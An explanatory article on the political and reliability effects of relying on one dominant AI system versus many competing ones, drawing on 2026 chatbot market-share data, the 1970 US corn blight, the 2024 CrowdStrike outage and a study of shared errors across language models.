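# Political effects of a single dominant AI system versus many competing ones

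## What it means for one AI system to dominate

A dominant AI system is one AI model, or one company's family of models, that most people and institutions in a society rely on. In a plural AI ecosystem, several separately controlled AI systems compete and users can switch between them. In 2026 these systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write and carry out tasks on a computer. Most people use them as assistants, or chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

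About half of ChatGPT messages ask for information or advice, according to an OpenAI study of roughly a million messages cited in Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. The questions range from who succeeded Lincoln to what to look for in a health plan. If one supplier gives nearly all the answers, its mistakes and its owner's preferences reach everyone at once. With many suppliers, people may no longer start from the same facts, and no single company can decide to slow the whole field down.

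Dependence can be hard to see when products have different brands. A monoculture, originally a farming term, exists when many users or decision-makers depend on the same crop variety, program or algorithm. A shared component is something rival products have in common, such as training data, a base model or a cloud provider. A market with many competing brands can still be a monoculture if they all rely on one shared component.

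### Counting at different levels

The number of AI systems a country relies on depends on where in the supply chain one counts. Chips and data centres are at the bottom of the chain. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised processors, and most developers rent computing power from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres for others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) explains that few firms operate at this level because only companies that can finance big projects themselves, or reserve capacity years ahead, can meet the high fixed costs. Their advantage then grows, because more computing power makes better models, which bring in customers whose money pays for the next data centre. Several models on the market may therefore run on one provider's cloud or one manufacturer's chips. The article reviews other people's research,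 and it is better evidence that this mechanism exists than of how large its effect is.

For example, OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* describes ChatGPT's storage system, which uses Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB as its database layer. Microsoft also sells a competing assistant, Copilot. A fault in the database could affect people who chose ChatGPT without considering Microsoft.

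Base models, the large trained models on which companies build their products, sit above the data centres. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so someone who turned from ChatGPT to Copilot for a second opinion could get it from much the same source. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run or alter a copy. Thousands of operators may control their own copies, and no company can withdraw them all, but every copy starts with the faults of the original.

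The number of competitors depends on whether one counts products, companies, owners or the governments with authority over them. One company may sell several products, and one investor may hold stakes in rival companies. Google, for example, makes Gemini and has also invested in Anthropic, which makes Claude. The number is much smaller when counting governments, because ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity all belong to American companies and DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese one. A user in Kenya who can choose among these six chatbots is choosing between developers under the authority of two foreign governments.

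An ecosystem with many competing AI systems is plural only if users can switch between them. A private person can do this in a minute. Marciniak points out that an organisation may face heavy switching costs if it has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products. When those costs are high, the organisation has few practical alternatives, even if there are many other suppliers.

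### ChatGPT's share of the market in 2026

Estimates of ChatGPT's share published in 2026 range from 45% to 92%, but they measure different things. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) and Fortune (2026) report figures from Sensor Tower and Apptopia, which estimate app use. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) covers website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by Graphite, a marketing firm, that combines app use and website visits. Search Engine Land published one firm's count of the visits that chatbots send to other websites.

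| Measure | Period | ChatGPT's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot apps (Apptopia) | early 2026 | 45.3% | Fortune |
| Users, apps and web (Sensor Tower) | end of May 2026 | 46.4% | Tech Newsday |
| Visits to chatbot websites | May 2026 | about 53% | Similarweb |
| Sessions, apps and web, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | EconoTimes |
| Visits passed on to other websites | to May 2026 | 92.4% | Search Engine Land |

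Sensor Tower's 46.4% and Graphite's 81% both cover apps and websites, but they differ mainly because Sensor Tower counts users. *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's own summary (Huang, 2026), defines the share by unique users and dates the fall below 50% to March. A person who tries Gemini once a month therefore counts as much as one who opens ChatGPT every hour. People who use both probably count once for each product, and about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in a given week, according to The Decoder.

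Graphite counts sessions, or separate stretches of use. A web session ends after 30 minutes without activity, and an app session is a period when someone has the app open and is using it. Graphite chose sessions because many people use several chatbots, and it had no way to remove these duplicates from a count of users.

Heavier use of ChatGPT explains much of the gap. Tech Newsday reports 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Huang puts the average ChatGPT user at about 215 minutes a month, against 100 for Gemini and 120 for Claude. By these numbers, ChatGPT has about 55% of the three products' users but 71% of the time spent on them. Graphite's figure is still ten points higher, and other differences must account for the rest. Graphite's figure is for September, and ChatGPT's sessions had started growing again in July after a flat year.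 It also leaves out Copilot and Meta AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports a February survey in which 17% of American adults said they use Copilot and 14% said they use Meta AI.

Graphite's 81% estimate for ChatGPT depends mostly on app data. Graphite uses data from Similarweb, which gives ChatGPT only about 53% on websites alone. In an earlier edition, Graphite found that 83% of use took place in mobile apps. If that still held in September, ChatGPT would need roughly 87% of app sessions to reach 81% overall. Graphite had compared some of Similarweb's web data with eight sites' own records, but it had no such records for apps, so it could not check the app data. Sensor Tower's user counts are also a private firm's estimates.

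By most measures, ChatGPT's share of chatbot use has fallen. Its share of website visits was about 76% in June 2025, and its share of sessions, measured across a slightly different set of chatbots, was 89% in the last quarter of that year. Its web visits stayed roughly flat while total visits to chatbots grew, and most of the share it lost went to Gemini. However, its share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites rose from roughly 84% in December 2025. Website owners therefore depend heavily on ChatGPT for visitors from chatbots. In a single month, ChatGPT's referrals to the sites in Search Engine Land's data fell from 448,412 to 213,345, probably because of a change to the model, while other chatbots' referrals held steady.

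The AI system that leads among the public may not lead among businesses. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses*, compared studies that OpenAI and Anthropic had made of their own users' conversations, and reported that ChatGPT was ahead in personal use and Claude in business. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* reported that Claude had only 3.3% of web traffic in February 2026 but a much stronger position among companies. Web traffic understates business use because firms often connect a model directly to their own software. A model could therefore become dominant inside banks or government offices even if few citizens have ever opened it.

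The share of AI use that goes to Chinese open-weight models is even harder to measure. DeepSeek, whose model weights are public, drew 3.2% of chatbot web traffic in February 2026. Yet Huang lists it with ChatGPT and Gemini as one of three products that together took nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Neither number includes use of the copies of DeepSeek's models that other organisations run on their own machines, sometimes under another name. Chinese developers' share of the AI that people rely on could therefore be well above their share of chatbot visits, but the difference can't be determined from consumer figures.

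On a strict reading, no assistant is dominant in the United States. ChatGPT comes closest, and 44% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they use it at all. Among heavy chatbot users, usage is closer to dominance by one assistant than to an even split.

### Four political effects

Social trust means people's confidence in one another and in shared sources of information. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether a new road will raise their taxes. If both ask the same assistant and accept its answer, they no longer disagree. But each may decide that the other believes nonsense if they ask different assistants and get different answers. A single system is therefore better for social trust for as long as people believe it. However, anyone who distrusts its owner has no other assistant to ask, and one exposed lie would damage the source that everybody shares. A sceptic has more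 reason to believe several independent assistants that agree than a single one.

Error correlation is the degree to which different systems go wrong on the same questions and in the same way. Suppose three assistants each wrongly answer one in ten questions about whether two medicines are safe together. If their errors are unrelated, a patient who asks all three will get three wrong answers to about one question in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all make the same errors, that rises to one in ten, and the patient gains nothing by asking more than one.

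For a whole population the comparison is less one-sided. Suppose a million people each ask one assistant the same question, and every assistant gets one question in ten wrong. On average, 100,000 people get a wrong answer, whether they all use one system or split among ten whose errors are unrelated. With one system, everybody gets a wrong answer to one question in ten, and nobody does on the other nine. With ten systems, about two questions in three produce a wrong answer for somebody, but people can notice the error by comparing answers. A single system's error is harder to notice but easier to repair once found. The errors of competing systems may not be unrelated in practice, since tests of several hundred language models have found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

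Correlated errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker someone applies to rejects them. If five landlords screen tenants with the same program and it misreads one applicant's records, all five will reject that applicant. Five different programs would give the applicant five separate chances, but they would be no improvement if each were much less accurate than the shared one.

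Capture happens when an owner, government or other party gains control of what a system says or does, against the interests of those who rely on it. A minister might press a company to keep its assistant from discussing a strike. If one system dominates, the minister has to win over only one company, and users have no other assistant to ask. With ten, the minister must win over most of them, and users can switch. But ten small companies may be poorer and easier to intimidate than one large one, and journalists and regulators can watch one company more closely than ten. Marciniak does not consider size wrong in itself, but sees the greatest danger to people's rights where they need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. A dominant system is hard to replace almost by definition, but law and public oversight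 can make its decisions easier to see and challenge.

Coordination means rivals acting together even though each would gain by acting alone. Two AI companies might both prefer to spend another month testing their new models, yet each releases early for fear that the other will. A company without rivals can take the extra month, but it may see no reason to, since its customers cannot leave if the product is bad. When several companies can communicate easily, it is easier for them to agree to test for longer, which protects the public, but also to raise prices or conceal faults, which harms it.

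### Where the evidence comes from

No society has yet lived under one AI system, so researchers can't compare such a society with one that has many and have to work from related cases. Farming, software and broadcasting have all at times depended heavily on one product or a few owners, and the records of those periods include the failures and how people responded. The AI market of 2025 and 2026 offers direct evidence about AI companies, but it is only partly concentrated and has only a few years of history.

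Discussion of more powerful systems rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. It often concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One question is whether unipolar outcomes, futures shaped by one overwhelmingly powerful AI or AI project, would be safer than multipolar ones, in which several check one another. The older cases of crops and television are only partly comparable to AI, because an AI system can be updated overnight and can hold a private conversation with each user.

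## The corn blight of 1970 in the United States

In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop. Farmers could choose among more than a hundred seed producers, but roughly 85% of the corn they planted had the same inherited trait, which made it especially vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Farmers could not tell from the brand names on the seed bags that the seeds shared this trait.

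### Why seed companies chose the same trait

By 1960 nearly all American corn was hybrid. Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, which are families of plants that breeders have fertilised for generations with their own or close relatives' pollen. The cross yields more than either parent, but plants grown from its seeds do not reliably yield as much, so farmers have to buy new seed every year, as Curry explains in *Breeding confusion* (2023).

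A corn plant makes pollen in the tassel at its top and forms seed in the ears lower down. To cross two lines, a company plants them near each other and removes the tassels from one, so that only pollen from the other can fertilise its ears. Crews did this detasseling by hand. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made it unnecessary, because plants with this trait produce no working pollen. The other parent carried a gene that restored fertility, so the farmer's crop could still pollinate itself.

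The trait lies in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, which a corn plant inherits from its mother. A company could therefore add it to its own inbred lines without changing most of their other qualities. Breeders had other sources of male sterility but preferred the Texas one because it did not break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*. All of the Texas cytoplasm came from a single plant found in that state.

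Curry notes that the trait had no advantage beyond making seed cheaper to produce. Each company still had good reason to adopt it, because a firm that kept paying for detasseling would have had higher costs than its rivals for much the same product. Bauer estimated in *The Corn Blight Problem*, a January 1972 Purdue University report, that 85% to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 carried the trait.

### The warnings before 1970

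As early as 1957, two plant breeders in the Philippines saw the fungus badly damage some of their hybrids, whose parent lines came from the United States and carried the Texas trait. They published reports in 1962 and 1965. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reposted chapter from a 1985 book, describes how two American scientists followed this up. Donald Duvick of Pioneer, the largest seed company, suggested that the trait weakened plants slightly and that Philippine conditions made this worse. Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same inbred lines in 1963, with and without the trait, and found no difference.

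Hooker's test could not have revealed the danger because it did not include the new strain, which scientists later named race T. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* explains that race T makes a toxin that the older American strain does not. The gene that saved labour by stopping plants from making pollen also made them vulnerable to race T.

A better warning came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus was causing yellow leaf blight. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically alike except that one of each pair had the Texas trait. The lines with the trait were susceptible and the others were resistant. In autumn 1968 Worf presented this result to seed producers and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites. Clyde Black, the trade's chief distributor of inbred seed, berated him. This account is Worf's own recollection, given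 about fifty years later in the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). If it is right, many competing seed companies shared a supplier as well as a trait, and that supplier opposed a change.

At least one seed company, Funk Brothers of Illinois, switched back to an older kind of hybrid after noticing by 1968 that the popular ones were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder strains of blight. Most other companies did not switch. Hooker saw signs of the new disease in Illinois in autumn 1969, but by then the companies had already harvested the seed they would sell for 1970. In spring 1970 he wrote that American hybrids came from many different inbred lines, but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform".

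### How the blight spread and what it cost

Bauer lists three conditions for the epidemic: a susceptible crop, a harmful strain of the fungus, and warm, damp weather. In 1970 much of the country had all three. Growers reported the disease in southern Florida in February, and by 18 June it had covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi. Winds carried the spores north into the Corn Belt, the Midwestern states that grow most of the country's corn, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days and kill a very susceptible plant within two weeks.

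Farmers in the Corn Belt had planted before they knew about the danger. *Crop seeds, part 1* (Heistad, 1984) reports that a neighbour drove over on a Sunday in August to tell Phil Specht, who worked a 900-acre farm in Iowa, that the corn was dying. On 1 August the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record harvest. During the panic that followed, estimates of the loss ran from 4% to half of the crop, and the department withheld its own figure for fear of moving the markets. Traders on the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged a record 193 million bushels in one day.

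*Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) gives the usual estimate of the loss, about 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) gives about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. These estimates are rough. Bauer compares the harvest with the forecast made before the blight reached the Corn Belt and finds a shortfall of about 700 million bushels out of 4.8 billion, but drought caused part of that shortfall. Shike's figure of 25% and Doyle's of more than a billion bushels are well above the other estimates, and Doyle's is inconsistent with the 15% given in the same chapter.

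The national average also conceals large regional differences. Some southern states lost more than half of their corn. Yields in the north and west stayed level or rose, according to *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012), which compares each county's harvest with its expected yield. Dry weather protected the western Corn Belt even though farmers there planted the same susceptible seed.

### How growers recovered

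The quickest remedy was to go back to hiring people to remove the tassels. Breeders still had corn with normal cytoplasm, which seed companies could multiply this way. Pioneer also had a new hybrid that it had not yet converted to the Texas trait. Terry Williams, a scientist at the company, gave his father enough of that seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana in 1970, and the field looked so healthy that farmers drove from all over to see it.

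Seed takes a season to grow, so some companies used the winter to raise a crop in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. By spring 1971 they had enough new seed for about 23% of the national crop, according to Doyle. Shike reports enough for about half, but that count includes seed that was only partly resistant. Companies sold some farmers blends of resistant and susceptible seed, and sold susceptible seed in the cooler and drier states that had escaped the worst of the blight. Some farmers paid two or three times the market price for resistant seed on the black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload.

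The harvest of 1971 set a record for yield per acre. Resistant seed helped, but Bauer considers the weather the most important reason. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. In late August, less than 20% of the corn acreage that Bauer's project was monitoring was moderately or severely infected. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, so replacing the faulty component had taken two growing seasons.

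### Many sellers without diversity

Many companies sold seed corn in 1970. In *Lucas v. Pioneer, Inc.* (1977), 19 farmers sued 116 producers over that year's seed, alleging that the companies knew, or should have known, that it was highly susceptible to the blight. The Supreme Court of Iowa ruled only on whether the farmers could sue as a group, not on what the companies had known.

Competition among these companies did not produce diversity in the trait that made their corn vulnerable to the blight. Each company had the same reason to save on labour, and none had to pay for the risk its choice created for everyone else. A farmer who switched brands would probably have bought seed with the same weakness.

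Historians and plant scientists disagree about who was to blame. Pat Mooney, a Canadian activist, wrote in 1979 that the many brand names had disguised the uniformity of the seed, and he blamed corporate control of plant breeding. Balint-Kurti and Pataky reject the common view that breeders made a catastrophic mistake, and see the blight as an unlucky result of a useful invention. Hooker's test supports their view for 1963, when a careful experiment found nothing wrong. Their view is harder to hold for 1968, when Worf and Arny had already connected the trait with disease. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, confirm that the fungus behind yellow leaf blight attacked the same kind of corn as race T. However, Worf was warning about a milder disease, and nobody in 1968 could have known how fast race T would spread.

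More varieties would not necessarily have helped. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* points out that very similar varieties may be sold under different names or share many of their genes. The six most popular inbred lines fell from 71% of corn land in 1969, before the blight, to 43% in 1980, but a comparison of 138 commercial hybrids from 1986 with those of 1981 found no increase in genetic diversity. Even genetically diverse plants can share a weakness. American chestnut trees varied a great deal genetically, yet a fungus almost wiped them out because they were all susceptible to it.

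Knowing about the risk may not be enough to change what people plant. In 1972 the National Academy of Sciences report *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* warned that other American crops were also dangerously uniform. A scientist who helped write it later calculated that pinto beans were the dry beans most at risk, above all in Colorado and Wyoming. Most growers kept planting the susceptible varieties, and in 1981 and 1982 a disease called rust destroyed 25% to 50% of the region's pinto bean yield. It made sense for an individual farmer to keep a variety that had done well so far, because one farm's switch would have done little to stop an epidemic.

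There is still a good case for uniform crops. Corn yields per acre more than doubled as hybrids replaced older varieties, and breeders' improvements account for about half of that increase. The Texas trait itself only made seed cheaper, so about a decade of lower production costs should be weighed against one bad harvest. The average price of hybrid seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974, partly because resistant seed was harder to produce, though general inflation must explain some of the rise. *Blight is right* (2012) notes that yields fell further in other years than in 1970 because of drought or floods.

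The loss was also bearable because the government released corn from its reserves and livestock farmers could feed their animals other grains. Most Americans noticed little more than slightly higher prices for some foods. The biologist Garrison Wilkes remarked that a failure on this scale would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half of their calories from corn.

### What carries over to AI

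The closest parallel in AI is a base model that competing products share, as Copilot and ChatGPT do. Building on the cheapest good model is as reasonable as the seed companies' choice was, but regulators can't tell how many products depend on that model unless companies disclose what they build on. Farming had a similar problem after the Department of Agriculture stopped recording how much land each variety occupied, because no one could then repeat the 1969 estimates.

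Hooker's 1963 test compared the right plants but used the wrong strain of fungus, so its reassuring result applied only to threats already present in Illinois. A company that tests a base model only against known problems likewise learns little about new ones, and every product built on that model has the same gap.

Backups are valuable in both agriculture and AI if they are ready to use. Corn with normal cytoplasm still existed, but in 1971 there was not enough seed for everyone who wanted it. A hospital that keeps a second AI supplier under contract has a similar problem if its staff have never used that supplier's system, or if the supplier could not serve all the hospitals that might switch on the same day.

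A software company can often correct a fault in hours and send the correction to every customer, whereas corn growers had to wait for seed to grow. But a central update can spread a new fault just as quickly, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. A flaw in a base model may also take months of retraining to remove, and people who run their own copies of an open-weight model have to install the new version themselves.

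Corn with the Texas trait grew well in the United States for years until the pathogen race T arrived, and in 1970 it still did well where the weather was dry. An AI system's ordinary mistakes don't need outside conditions like these. A model that has a tax rule wrong gives wrong answers to everyone who asks about it, in every region, from its first day. Such errors also don't spread between users as spores do, which is one reason to be careful with the comparison. Some philosophers have further doubts about applying it to hiring algorithms. Security flaws are more like the blight, since a weakness that many products share may do no harm for years until an attacker discovers it.

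## The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The underlying flaw had been in its software since February, and no attacker was involved. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals lost access to records and some American emergency lines stopped working. Yet the crashed computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

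### How the update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in start-up so it can catch malicious programs that also start early. When an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and carry on, but a failure in the kernel can stop the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent out small files describing new attack techniques without these stages. It classed them as data rather than code, and customers had little control over when they arrived.

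CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch in the number of input fields. A new type of detection file, which the company had added in February, defined 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. In the company's tests, and in the first four files it sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. Like Hooker's 1963 test of corn, the company's tests left out the condition that mattered, in this case a file with no wildcard in the 21st field.

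On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected any computer that had been switched off. Most machines that had already crashed were harder to fix. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* advised users that restarting a computer as many as 15 to 20 times might keep it on long enough to download the correction. Otherwise, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. Encrypted disks required a recovery key first, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer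 aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations could not get their keys because of the outage. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July.

### The damage and its cost

By the middle of the first afternoon, Delta Air Lines and its affiliates had cancelled more than 1,100 flights, United more than 500 and American 450, according to OPB (2024). Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which did not use the software, had each cancelled fewer than six. Delta went on to cancel about 7,000 flights over several days and said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Fortune (2024) reports Delta's estimate of $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in costs.

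The best evidence on hospitals comes from Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-connected systems to detect ransomware attacks, and they found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with usable data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and viewing scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The team could not tell from outside whether staff had found ways around a failure, and they did not measure harm to patients. Some of the disruptions may have had other causes, but one of the team's two methods detected 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before.

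The effect on 911 service varied from place to place. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland could answer 911 calls but had to write down the details by hand, while police in Middletown, Ohio, said calls were not getting through at all. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reports that Alaska's 911 system was down, at least intermittently, for about seven hours. The telephone networks kept working, so officials could give people other numbers to call.

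Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Airlines lost $860 million of this, while manufacturers, with far higher revenues, lost only $36 million, according to Computer Weekly. Parametrix sells insurance against technology outages, and its estimate comes from a model rather than company accounts. The model leaves out smaller companies, public services and knock-on effects, so the full cost was probably higher. But it counts all six airlines on the list as affected, including Southwest, which cancelled hardly any flights.

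Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, leaving CrowdStrike's customers to bear most of the rest unless they could recover it in court. Delta sued CrowdStrike, arguing that a test on even one computer would have exposed the fault. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed some of Delta's fraud claims but let the airline try to prove gross negligence, as KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports.

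### Why so few computers caused so much damage

CrowdStrike had about 15% of the market for its kind of security software in 2023, but its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, according to Firstpost (2024). Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) notes that the company's website also listed 41 American states as customers. Many other people depend on services these organisations run, so a family whose own laptop worked could still miss a flight or have an operation postponed. A regulator looking only at market share would have seen a moderately sized company in a competitive market.

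Parametrix argues that organisations increased their shared risk by installing a tool meant to reduce it. As with the seed companies before the corn blight, none of them had to consider how many others were making the same choice.

Differences in software limited the damage. Mac and Linux computers did not crash. Software companies mostly run Linux on their cloud servers, so they suffered less than airlines or banks. China escaped almost entirely because few organisations there use CrowdStrike, according to the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*. But a few domestic companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, dominate China's cloud market, so a failure at one of them could do similar damage there.

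Governments did not fully know who depended on CrowdStrike. Tully and colleagues know of no American body that can track the state of hospitals' systems in near real time. The Federal Communications Commission requires telephone companies to report outages but has only limited authority over software suppliers. After the failure, though, it was easy to see whom to hold responsible. CrowdStrike published its technical explanation within three weeks, and a congressional subcommittee questioned one of its executives in September. Dozens of smaller failures at different companies would probably have received less scrutiny.

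### The dispute over software monoculture

Security specialists had been arguing about this kind of dependence for two decades. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited a market estimate that Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. It argued that this dominance endangered society because a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could exploit the same weakness in almost every machine. Backup computers protect against random breakdowns, but they are little help against an attack that can disable them too, so protection against such attacks requires different kinds of computer.

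Geer and colleagues also thought customers could not fix this by themselves, because anyone who needed to exchange Microsoft Office documents had a strong reason to stay with Windows. They proposed that Microsoft publish the technical details rivals needed to make compatible products, and that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

The report was controversial from the start. Geer's employer fired him, and Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the co-authors had weakened their independence by publishing with a trade association that had spoken out against Microsoft during the American antitrust case.

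Other critics disputed the argument against monoculture itself. RedMonk (2003) pointed out that a company using two operating systems has to watch for weaknesses in both. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) added that security staff are scarce and would protect one web server program better than eight. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later listed flaws in the case against monoculture in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know less, and that two varieties are little better than one, since diversity in nature comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes.

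In 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on a US Air Force plan to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their report, in Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates attacks by the weakness they exploit:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one careful setup for every machine.
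- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since every machine has the same errors.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and use the trust that others place in it. Diversity can make these worse, because an attacker has more kinds of machine to choose from and needs to break into only one.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and add artificial diversity. Artificial diversity randomly changes each copy of a program, such as where it stores things in memory, so that an attack designed for one copy fails on another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defended the same combination. The advice depended on configuration attacks being common, which the workshop participants believed but had no data to confirm.

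The events of 2024 support part of each side's case. Geer and colleagues were right that a shared flaw can disable critical services together, and that spare machines of the same kind do not help. Their limit on operating systems would have spared many computers in airlines and hospitals, since only Windows crashed. But they worried mainly about attacks spreading between machines, whereas in 2024 every machine got the fault directly from a trusted supplier. One of their own examples, the 2003 Slammer worm, did its damage because many users had not installed a six-month-old correction, while CrowdStrike's file did damage because it reached everyone within about an hour.

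Artificial diversity, the remedy that Birman and Schneider recommended, would not have helped, because rearranging memory does not supply a missing 21st value. They acknowledged that it often turns a break-in into a crash, and a crash was the problem in 2024. However, their argument about skilled staff still holds. An organisation that divided its security team between two products might have avoided this failure but been easier to hack the rest of the time.

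### AI services and their cloud providers

Most AI assistants run in data centres rather than on their users' computers. When an assistant fails, all its users lose it at once, but their computers still work, and engineers can repair the service without visiting every office. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover from the CrowdStrike failure than those using the cloud. An AI outage should therefore usually be quicker to repair than that failure was, though even a short one could be serious for a hospital that had stopped training staff to work without the assistant.

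Cloud failures also affect different organisations. Parametrix monitors more than 6,000 software companies, of which about 300 report a service interruption on a normal working day. On 18 July 2024, 419 reported one when part of Microsoft's Azure cloud failed. The number rose to 700 on the day of the CrowdStrike failure, but some earlier outages had pushed it above 1,000. Hospitals, by contrast, were less exposed to failures at the big cloud providers than to CrowdStrike. That could change as they adopt AI services, because a hospital that buys an assistant also depends on the cloud that the assistant uses.

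AI companies can make changes like the one in CrowdStrike's faulty file. For example, a company doesn't need to retrain its model to rewrite the standing instructions its assistant receives before every conversation. If it tests new models thoroughly but treats these instructions as minor text, a mistake in them could reach all its users within minutes. Users would notice at once if the assistant stopped working, but perhaps not if its answers became slightly worse.

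### What a second supplier would have changed

Organisations that used another security product, or none, fared well that day. They included Southwest and Alaska Airlines, as well as Bartlett Regional Hospital in Juneau, which reported no disruption, according to the Juneau Empire. When a country has several suppliers and one fails, some airlines still fly and some hospitals still operate normally, but this does little for a patient whose only nearby hospital uses the one that failed.

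A second supplier can lower or raise an organisation's risk of losing all its computers, depending on how the organisation uses it. Suppose two security products each have a 1% chance a year of crashing every computer they run on, and their faults are unrelated. An airline using one product has a 1% chance of losing all its computers. If it puts one product on half of them and the other on the rest, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and a 0.01% chance of losing all in the same year. If it installs both products on every computer, the chance of losing them all rises to about 2%, because either product can crash the machine.

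Dividing computers between two security products helps only if half of them can do the essential work. An emergency call centre could give alternate desks different software, but an airline might not be able to do the same if its crew scheduling ran on one group of servers. The division would also not protect against a fault in Windows itself. Keeping a second product in reserve would not have helped either, because the affected computers could not start and so could not install it.

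If an AI assistant fails, an office worker can switch to another supplier's on the same computer, unless both depend on the cloud service that failed. A bank that has built a model into its own software would need to have tested the replacement beforehand, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions.

Releasing updates in stages would have prevented most of the damage without a second supplier. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, assuming it noticed the problem before continuing. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and lets customers choose when to receive them. As a result, some computers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

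## A test of 350 language models

An AI system can expose a rival's error only if it answers differently. In 2025 researchers compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer roughly two to three times as often as they would have by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Most tests of newer models have also found many shared errors, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from the questions.

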